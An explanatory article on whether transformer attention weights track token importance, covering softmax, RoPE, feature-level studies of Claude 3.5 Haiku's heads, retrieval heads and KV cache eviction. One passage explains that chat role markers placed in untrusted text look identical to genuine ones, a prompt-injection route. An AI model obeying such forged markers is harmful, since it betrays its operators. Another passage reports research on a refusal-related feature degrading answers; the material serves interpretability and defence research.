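# Whether transformer attention weights tokens by importance

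## How attention assigns weight, and what "importance" can mean

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, combines information from different places in a text. For each word it processes, the model computes one positive number for that word and one for every word before it. These numbers, called attention weights, sum to one, and the model mixes information from the words in those proportions. People often read the weights as a ranking and assume that a word with a large weight matters.

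A transformer prioritizes some words over others in the sense that its attention weights are unequal. But the model recomputes the weights at every step, and a word that receives most of the weight at one step may receive almost none at the next. Whether the weights track importance depends on the sense of "important", and everyday usage doesn't distinguish between several senses. Separating them requires some knowledge of how attention works.

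### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum of the first vector and the layers' outputs the residual stream.

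Two kinds of component, feed-forward networks and attention heads, add to each token's residual stream. Feed-forward networks process each token's stream separately. Only attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each layer has several heads, and each head adds its output to the stream independently of the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the first transformer, a translation system with eight heads per layer.

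After the first layer, the residual stream at a token's position no longer represents that token alone, because attention heads have added information from earlier positions. When a head in the twentieth layer puts weight on the token "Paris", it is weighting the vector at that position, which may carry as much information about the rest of the sentence as about the city. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" to the older term "embedding" partly for this reason.

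A head uses three learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from each token's residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares a token's query with the key of each token so far. The value is what a token contributes when it receives weight. To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

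The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This keeps a model that is learning to predict the next token from seeing that token in advance.

On its own, the dot product of a query and a key does not depend on how far apart their tokens are, so the model needs information about position from somewhere else. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each token's initial vector. Many later models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Turning two arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. The pairs turn at different speeds. In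 the standard setting, the fastest turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, 2024). If a query and a key both start as (1, 0) in the fastest pair, that pair adds 1 to their dot product at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one, −0.99 at distance three and 0.96 at distance six. RoPE's design does not guarantee that the link between tokens fades with distance, although Su and colleagues list this among its properties. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key receives its largest weight at exactly that distance.

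### The formula

Write $q_i$ for the query of the current token, at position $i$, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the key and value of a token at position $j$. With RoPE, the query and key are the vectors after rotation. The head computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The middle expression is the softmax function. It exponentiates every score, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the resulting attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and one more learned matrix converts the sum $o_i$ to the full width of the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues wrote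 the weighted sum for all queries at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. The condition $m \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask. In practice, the software sets every forbidden score to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$, the number of entries in each key. The 2017 model had 64 entries per key, so its raw dot products would typically spread about 8 units either side of 0. Softmax turns a lead of 8 units into a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1, so one token would get almost all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls because the gradients, which the network uses to learn, become extremely small. Dividing by 8 reduces the typical spread to 1.

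Softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other visible tokens' scores as well as its own, which matters for any claim that weights measure importance. The ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores. If one token's score is higher by 1, its weight is about 2.7 times the other's, and if it is higher by 3, about 20 times. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Every visible token gets some weight, and the weights must sum to one, so a head has to distribute its full attention even when nothing in the text suits the query. This constraint comes up again with attention sinks, which are tokens that take a large share of the weight whatever their content. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining why a head attended to one position may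 require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

The formula also separates two functions. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable circuits. A token can have a key that strongly matches the query without having a useful value.

Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. A model that generates text can therefore compute them once and store them in a KV cache for later queries to use. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The model fixes each token's key before any later query exists. For the model to use a name on page 2 to answer a question on page 40, the name's key must suit that question, even though the model computed the key before reading the question.

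Models of 2026 mostly vary this scheme instead of abandoning it. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts 138 entries in a gallery of language-model designs. Only one has no self-attention, and only four use the classic arrangement in which every head has its own keys and values. Ninety-six belong to a family in which several heads typically share one set, so a single key has to serve several queries at the same position. Another 36 store keys and values in compressed form. A more radical change is to use softmax attention in only some layers. According to Raschka's *Hybrid attention*, the open model Qwen3-Next uses it in 12 of its 48 layers, while the other 36 keep a running summary of fixed size. Those 36 layers have no softmax weights on individual earlier tokens, so any claim about what such a model "attends to" covers only a quarter of its layers.

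### Three keys and two queries

A small example shows how the formula ranks tokens. Suppose three tokens have the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the current token has the query (1, 0). The scaling factor is left out for simplicity. The dot products are 2, 0 and 1, and their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their total, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. For another token with the query (0, 1), the same three keys get weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

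| Key | Score under query (1, 0) | Weight | Score under query (0, 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |

The token that ranked first now ranks last, although the keys have not changed. The ranking depends on the query as well as the keys, so we can't say which of the three tokens is most important without specifying a query. With the query (1, 1), all three scores are equal and each token gets a third of the weight. Restoring the scaling factor would flatten the weights under the query (1, 0) to about 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28 without changing their order.

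In a real model, the query and the key each have dozens of entries or more, and both come from residual streams that already mix information from many tokens, but the structure is the same. In the plain form of attention, the score is bilinear, meaning that it is proportional to either vector when the other is held fixed, so it depends on both.

### Five senses of "important"

When someone says that a model treats a token as important, the claim could be any of the following.

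1. *The token is relevant to this query.* Its key matches the query that the head is processing now. The attention score measures this, and the table above shows how completely it can change from one query to the next.

2. *The token is attractive to every query.* Its key scores well whatever the later query is, which is query-independent importance. Add a fourth token to the example, with the key (3, 3). It scores 3 under either query and takes 0.64 of the weight both times. But even this is not a property of the key alone, since under the query (−1, −1) the same key would score −6 and come last. "Every query" can only mean every query that the head in fact produces, and a key can attract all of those only if they have something in common.

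3. *The token has a high weight.* This is its share after softmax, so it depends on the company the token keeps. The arrival of the key (3, 3) cuts the weight of the key (2, 0) under the query (1, 0) from 0.67 to 0.24, although its score is still 2 and it is exactly as relevant as before. With thousands of competitors the same arithmetic produces attention dilution.

4. *The token makes a large contribution to the head's output.* What it adds is its value multiplied by its weight, so a long value vector can make up for a small weight. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, accordingly multiply the weight by the length of the value vector, as it arrives in the residual stream, to get the size of what a token adds. Direction matters as well, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.

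5. *The model's answer would change without the token.* Here the test is an intervention. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the simplest version: delete the token, run the model again, and take the difference in the probability of the word in question.

A measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) propose in *Contribution Weights* puts the fourth sense into a formula:

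$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j).$$

Here the values and the output are the vectors after the head's last matrix has converted them to the width of the residual stream. The first factor is the attention weight, and the second is the length of the token's value divided by the length of the output. The third measures how closely their directions match, from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all visible tokens sum to one, as the weights do, but a single contribution can be negative, which means that the token partly cancels what the others produce.

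A token's weight no longer matches its contribution to the output once the values in the example differ in length. With the three original keys and the query (1, 0), the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the tokens have the values (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), the output is about (0.07, 0.58), which points almost entirely along the second axis. By the formula, the first token contributes the least, about 1 per cent of the output, even though it has the largest weight. The second token supplies about 15 per cent and the third 83 per cent.

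The senses also apply at different scales, which is one reason people arguing about them often talk past each other. Relevance, weight and contribution concern one head and one query. Query-independent importance concerns one head and many queries. The effect of removal concerns the whole model and one particular answer, because deleting a token removes it from every head in every layer and from the later tokens that would have picked up its information and passed it on. A token can matter to an answer through that indirect route even when the final token's query gives it hardly any weight. Removal is also an imperfect measure, because the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training, and because when researchers switch off a component inside a model, other components sometimes take over its work. Ferrando and colleagues discuss both problems.

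The difference between these senses matters when engineers try to reduce memory use. A full KV cache takes up a lot of memory, so some systems delete the entries of tokens that seem dispensable. They have to choose those tokens before later queries arrive, when they can measure relevance to the current query but need to estimate the effect on everything still to come. Kim and Park argue that the tokens receiving the most immediate attention don't necessarily have the largest effect on later computation.

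### Where a priority could come from

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values from residual streams, and the formula has no separate input for a token's rank. An operator's instruction and a sentence from a web page the model is reading reach the head as vectors of the same kind.

Chat systems mark the boundaries between such texts with special tokens that open an instruction or a user's turn. But these markers are vocabulary entries, and their vectors come from the same table as every other token's. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that they therefore cannot guarantee the separation, because a marker inserted into untrusted text produces the same vector as a genuine one. A few experimental designs come closer to encoding a rank. Instructional Segment Embedding, a method compared in *Stronger Enforcement of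 Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025), adds to each token's vector a trainable vector for its level of privilege. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of tokens that count as data, so the same word has one vector inside an instruction and another inside a document. Both designs put the label in the token's vector. The attention formula still has no rule that gives a privileged token more weight, and an attention head can use the label only as far as it has learned to in training.

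Some newer models select tokens before applying softmax. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, a small extra component scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. The component computes new scores for each query through a learned comparison between the query and the earlier tokens' representations, so the selection depends on the query, even though it can look like a ranking by importance.

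The architecture itself treats tokens unequally only by position. Under the causal mask, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every token can attend to the first one but only the last token can attend to the last. Many models also have sliding-window layers, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, five of every six layers have such a window, 1,024 tokens wide. In those layers, a token 2,000 places back gets no weight directly, however well its key would have matched. The model has to learn any other priority, such as giving an instruction more weight than a quotation, in training, through the matrices that turn residual streams into queries and keys.

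## Relevance to the current query: what attention heads look for

We cannot tell from the attention formula alone which query-key matches get high scores in a trained model. The best evidence that heads select tokens for their relevance to the current query comes from experiments in which researchers identify what a query and a key respond to, alter it, and check whether the attention weights change.

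### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is a single number, so you can't tell from it what made two tokens match. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic break the score into parts. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features are active on a recognisable kind of text, such as titles like "Aunt" and "Mr.", and researchers label them accordingly.

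Because the score is bilinear, replacing each residual stream with its sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query's token and one from the key's:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} z_{ia}\, z_{jb}\, g_{ab} \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here $z_{ia}$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the current token, $z_{jb}$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the earlier one, and $g_{ab}$ is the score the two features would produce on their own at unit strength. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, in its version of this sum, that the pairwise numbers come from the model's weights alone. Training therefore fixes which pairs raise or lower a head's score, and the text determines which pairs are present.

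Suppose the current token has one active feature, "a name comes next", with strength 2, and an earlier token has the features "name" with strength 3 and "place" with strength 1. If the head's $g$ is 0.5 for the pair with "name" and −1 for the pair with "place", the two terms are 3 and −2, and the score is their sum, 1.

The bias terms come from the part of the reconstruction that is the same for every text. When this constant part on the query side interacts with a feature on the key side, it raises or lowers the score of the token with that feature for every query. The error terms cover whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

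This explains attention scores, but not the competition between positions that softmax adds. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the terms for competing tokens, but they have to pick out the important negative ones by hand. The basic version of their method also omits RoPE's rotation, so it doesn't account for the effect of position.

### Aunt Sally

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which the model predicts B after a sequence A B … A. A head at the second "Aunt" has to attend to "Sally", the token that followed the first "Aunt", but the word "Sally" alone doesn't show that "Aunt" came before it. The model therefore needs two kinds of head in different layers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, calls the induction circuit.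 A previous-token head first passes information from each token to the next one, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find a token preceded by "Aunt".

Kamath and colleagues found both steps in Haiku. At the first mention of "Sally", a group of heads attends to "Aunt". Their scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding a name" features on the key side. These heads add features to the position of "Sally" that mark it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because their scores favour names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. They carry the name to the second "Aunt", where the model uses it to predict "Sally".

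To test this account, the researchers chose the heads that did most to connect the two positions, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the computation of attention scores, so the information that the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed intact. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead, which is strong evidence that the match itself mattered.

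It is less clear why Kamath and colleagues had to alter so many heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers start attending to it and make up for the loss. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that an attention score can contain several matches at once. At the second "Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key of "Sue". Features for names of aunts and uncles in the query and key also interact, while the cross terms between these two matches are weak. The query-side bias interacts with features for names in general, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is.

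Induction also occurs in models other than Claude. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how strongly heads in eight small open models attend to the token after an earlier match. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, and switching off that head impaired copying. But switching off the feed-forward network in the same layer did at least comparable damage, so attention is only part of the mechanism.

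The match can also be looser than a repeated word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified heads that copy whole words and their meanings instead of single tokens, and found them responsible for tasks such as translating a word. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that matches rhymes. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends from that word to the line break after "dream". The query carries a feature for the vowel sound, and the key carries a feature for a line break after that sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

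The feature account doesn't explain which earlier token the model favours when several fit, such as when a text names three aunts. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter but did not study it. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that the induction heads of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in which candidate they attend to, and that this depends on context.

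### A multiple-choice question

The second case is closer to what people usually mean by relevance, because the right token doesn't resemble anything in the query. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features become active on the tokens of 1945 as the model processes the options. At the final position, just before the answer letter, other features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. In a small group of heads, these query features interact positively with the "correct answer" features in the keys, so the heads attend to option B and carry its letter to the final position.

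The researchers then edited the mark by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and, in some runs, also adding them to option A or C. The model's answer changed with these edits, which supports the idea that the heads attend to whichever option carries the mark. It is only partly clear how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The features for "1945" and for the end of the war both contribute, but error terms hide how the information moves between tokens.

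Some of these heads' preference for "correct answer" keys comes from the constant part of the query, so they have some tendency to attend to a correct answer even when no question is pending. The multiple-choice context strengthens this tendency.

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that context can stop attention heads from reliably attending to an option marked as correct. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question. In 93 per cent of cases, the "correct answer" features were still stronger on the correct option than on the wrong one, but the answer-selection heads no longer attended to the correct option reliably. A "refuse and redirect" feature had become active on the query side, and it interacted negatively with "harm detection" features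 on the key side.

When the researchers suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. They got the same result by suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. So an option can be marked as correct and still not be chosen, because the query also responds to other features in the keys. In the keys, suppressing harm detection on the correct option did not consistently restore the answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

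The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises a problem for the whole account. When the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents their keys from depending on the question, so the keys generally can't mark which option is correct. Yet in three combinations of Llama 3 model and task, the models scored above 90 per cent in either order, and nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders.

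The post concludes that a "correct answer" mark can't be the only mechanism, or even the main one. The causal mask rules it out as the only mechanism, but it is less certain that it isn't the main one. The same heads could read different features in the two orders, and the test misses heads that act only through later heads. The post acknowledges both limits.

Work on lists suggests how a model might handle multiple-choice questions whether the question comes before or after the options. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads whose queries encode a criterion, such as "is a fruit". They could extract the criterion and apply it to another list, even one in a different language. They also found a second strategy, in which the model checks each item as it reads it and stores the result at the item. A "correct answer" feature looks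 like one of these stored results. If the question came last, the criterion would have to be in the query instead. It remains a conjecture that models use these strategies for multiple-choice questions.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, tested such heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B without an autoencoder. They isolated the directions that encode the category by comparing how queries align with the keys of items in the requested category and with the keys of other items. When they swapped the components along these directions between two keys, for example those of a fruit and an animal, attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random components of the same size had much less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, so the category explains only part of the match.

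### The same heads on ordinary text

A head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions may do something else in a novel. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head attends to across a broad range of text. None of the examples that most strongly activated the answer-selection head were multiple-choice questions. They included other cases where the model was about to repeat something from the context.

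In each case that Luger and colleagues analysed, the key carried a feature marking some content as relevant, and the query carried a feature for being about to produce content with that mark. The features differed between cases, and those for a sentiment-classification task were not active on multiple-choice questions. But the head's key matrix maps several of these "relevant content" features close together, although they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. This head is the closest thing in these studies to a general relevance detector. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single behaviour, but they are unsure. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

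Another head performs three unrelated tasks. Earlier work linked it to measuring line width, for which it attends from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a year to the first, since the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and it connects the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each task. "Relevant" therefore has three meanings for this head, and the current token determines which one applies. For unexplained reasons, the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

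Conversely, one behaviour sometimes seems to be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could draw on several heads. When they limited every feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A description of a single head may therefore cover only part of a match.

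### When the match is a mismatch

Two tokens can get a high score without being similar, as a middle-layer head in Haiku shows. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city.

This happens because the head's matrices reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, their vectors have an average cosine of 0.17. After the matrices turn them into a query and keys, the average is −0.47, compared with close to zero for cities in other countries. The head has learned to lower the scores of items that belong with the query, so the one that doesn't belong scores highest. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

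Kamath and colleagues had found two related behaviours in heads that check statements. Given the statement that a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads in Haiku attend from the colour to the fruit. If the statement is that a banana is red, "discordance" heads do so instead, since the relevant token for a head that detects errors is the one that doesn't fit. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature in the queries for the true statement and added a "red" one, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

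In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same-set suppression head also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the position of "a", and the suppression head was responding to those features. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the median was 0.27 when they used 51 other African countries. A list of the most-attended words could wrongly suggest that this head treats the word "a" itself as important.

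Luger and colleagues consider this head only partly explained, because many of its examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern. They also studied one query and one key at a time, so their method would not reveal a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which a head could implement by giving A a higher score than B.

### Retrieval heads

Feature studies examine a few heads closely, while a second line of research uses a cruder test on many open models. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a short statement, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. As the model wrote its answer, they checked whether each head gave its largest weight to the token in the needle that the model was producing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies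 in this way, averaged over about 600 tests per model. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for being called a retrieval head.

They then disabled the top-scoring heads. Disabling 50 of them, about 5 per cent of all heads, brought every model they tested below 50 on the needle test, whereas disabling random heads did much less harm. The models remained fluent, but one that should have recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park suggested a different outing. Performance hardly fell on tasks that the models could answer directly from memory, but it did fall on step-by-step reasoning, because that requires a model to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

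Later work confirms that retrieval heads matter. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found that they made up 4 to 9 per cent of heads in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In OLMo-2, masking 87 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Disabling the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 RoPE entries in the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 0.18, compared with 0.98 when 32 random entries were disabled. A match that relies on these slow entries can persist across a long text.

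The list of heads has since changed. Wu and colleagues' test scores heads on literal copying, so it misses those that find a passage by its meaning. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead added up the attention weight each head sends from the question to the passages containing the evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying test. Masking their set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the copying set did far less damage.

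Zhang and colleagues also used the weights of the selected heads to rank documents. On a standard collection of search tasks, the ranking from Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 on average, against 38.4 for BM25, a classic keyword method. This is unusually direct evidence that the weights of some heads track relevance, because the ranking used nothing else from the model. They did, however, first subtract the weight each document received when the question was just "N/A", to correct for attention unrelated to the question.

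Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score a head by how much its output from the needle favours the correct answer. Their test questions require an inference, such as naming a person from a clue about the Eiffel Tower. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads by this measure reduced the match with the reference answers from 0.401 to zero, though the model could still do simple arithmetic and recall known facts. Disabling the heads on the best copying-based list reduced the match only to 0.292. A control that chose heads by attention weights alone came fairly close to the output measure, at 0.148, and found more damaging heads on one of six models, so the advantage of measuring output varies. Whether attention weights measure influence in general is a separate question.

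The heads that do the retrieval change even within one answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each generated token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads passed at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads passed at least once. Masking the heads active at each step did more harm than masking the same number of heads with the best average scores. Other heads took over some of the copying, as in the Aunt Sally experiment, but masking 20 heads per step still reduced accuracy from 1.0 to 0.0.

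The lists also depend on the method. Bayram compared two ways of detecting retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the resulting sets shared only 22 per cent of their combined members. Masking detected heads also does not always do more damage than masking random ones. In *HeadMem* (2026), masking 16 detected heads in Llama 3.1 8B did more damage than masking a random set of the same size in 20 of 23 comparisons. With 64 heads, it did more damage in all ten comparisons. A published list of retrieval heads is better read as a sample from a larger, shifting group than as a complete inventory.

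## Whether some tokens draw attention from every query

The heads in the previous section attend to different tokens as the query changes, but part of each query stays the same. In the head that selects answers, this constant part biases attention toward "correct answer" keys. A token whose key closely matches the constant part attracts attention whatever the model is processing. This query-independent importance can be separated from relevance with a line of algebra.

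### Splitting the query

Take all the queries that a head produces over some body of text and compute their average, $\bar q$. Every single query equals this average plus its own deviation from it. Because the dot product is linear, the score splits in the same way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\bar q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{(q_i - \bar q)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

The first term depends on the token but not on the current query, so it raises or lowers the token's score by the same amount for every query. The second term changes from query to query.

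In the three-key example, the queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and their deviations from it are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). We now add a fourth token with the key (2, 2), again leaving out the scaling factor.

| Key | Average part | Deviation part, query (1, 0) | Deviation part, query (0, 1) | Weight, query (1, 0) | Weight, query (0, 1) | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
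| (2, 0) | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The new key scores 2 under both queries, and all of that comes from the average part. It ties with (2, 0) under one query and with (0, 2) under the other, but it receives the most total weight across the two queries.

In the last column, the key (2, 0) receives more weight on average than (1, 1), even though both have the same average part. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token gains more weight from a high score under one query than it loses from a low score under another. A high average weight can therefore come from moderate scores under every query or from very high scores under a few.

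Any set of queries has an average, so the split is always possible. Whether some tokens draw attention from every query depends on how much the first term varies between tokens compared with the second. It also depends on the text, because a head may have one average query over novels and another over computer code.

*Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) describes future queries by a mean and a covariance, which measures how they scatter around the mean. It replaces softmax attention with a simpler linear model and calculates how much the attention output reveals about the query. Of the two, only the covariance affects the result. This makes sense because a token that every query attends to equally does not make the output differ between queries. The paper's practical method for choosing which tokens to keep nevertheless uses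 both. It favours tokens whose values add something new, and gives extra weight to those whose keys align with the average of past queries.

### Heavy hitters

Engineers became interested in tokens that receive attention from many queries because they needed to save memory. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) added up the attention weight that each token received over many queries. The totals followed a power law, and a small set of tokens, which the paper called heavy hitters, received far more than the rest. Accuracy fell drastically when the heavy hitters were masked. Words that often occur together with others in the data tended to have high totals.

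H2O keeps only the heavy hitters and the most recent tokens in the KV cache. Future queries aren't available during generation, so H2O ranks tokens by the attention they have received so far. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked as well as a ranking that also counted later queries.

A running total is a rough measure, though. More queries can attend to an early token than to a late one, so the total is higher for early tokens even if every query spreads its attention evenly. It also can't distinguish steady attention from a few bursts.

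The same work found that individual queries concentrate their attention on few tokens. In almost every layer of the open model OPT, more than 95 per cent of the attention weights were below a hundredth of the largest weight for the same query. This doesn't show whether different queries concentrate on the same tokens, and two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers to that question.

### One direction for each set of keys

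*A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (Shijo and Yoshihama, 2026) examines whether a token's key is enough to predict how much attention the token will receive. For a single query it is, because ranking tokens by attention weight is the same as ranking them by the dot product of their keys with that query. For many queries together, there may be no single vector that produces the right ranking. Shijo and Yoshihama show that the error from using one vector depends on how much the queries scatter, and that one direction works well if the queries vary little along the directions in which the keys differ.

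They then tested how well it works on 192 English documents from Wikipedia, the web and news sites. In a typical document, the first 4,096 tokens served as the context and the next 128 as the future. Several query heads often share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. For each KV head in each layer, they averaged the weight each context token received from the future queries. They then fitted the direction in key space that best predicted the logarithm of this average.

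The fit excluded the first four tokens. These are the usual attention sinks, the extreme case of tokens that attract many queries, and the system always keeps them. The result therefore can't be explained by sinks among the tokens that the direction had to predict.

At first, a direction fitted to one document often predicted attention poorly in another. RoPE rotated the directions differently for documents of different lengths, so Shijo and Yoshihama turned each direction back by the angle for the position where its context ended. In Llama-3.2-1B, one common direction then accounted for 86 per cent of the variance among the aligned directions. Much of what attracts later queries therefore seems to depend on the KV head rather than the particular document.

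The researchers also tested the common direction on 160 new examples per model from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. In four models, the predicted ranking of tokens had an average rank correlation of between 0.69 and 0.73 with the attention the tokens actually received, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fitted direction also did better than one based on the mean query, as one would expect if average weight and average score can rank tokens differently.

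With a correlation of about 0.7, the current query can still have a large effect on attention, and individual results vary widely around the averages. One KV head in Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.87 on a meeting summarisation task but only 0.06 on trivia questions, where its common direction barely predicted which tokens would receive attention.

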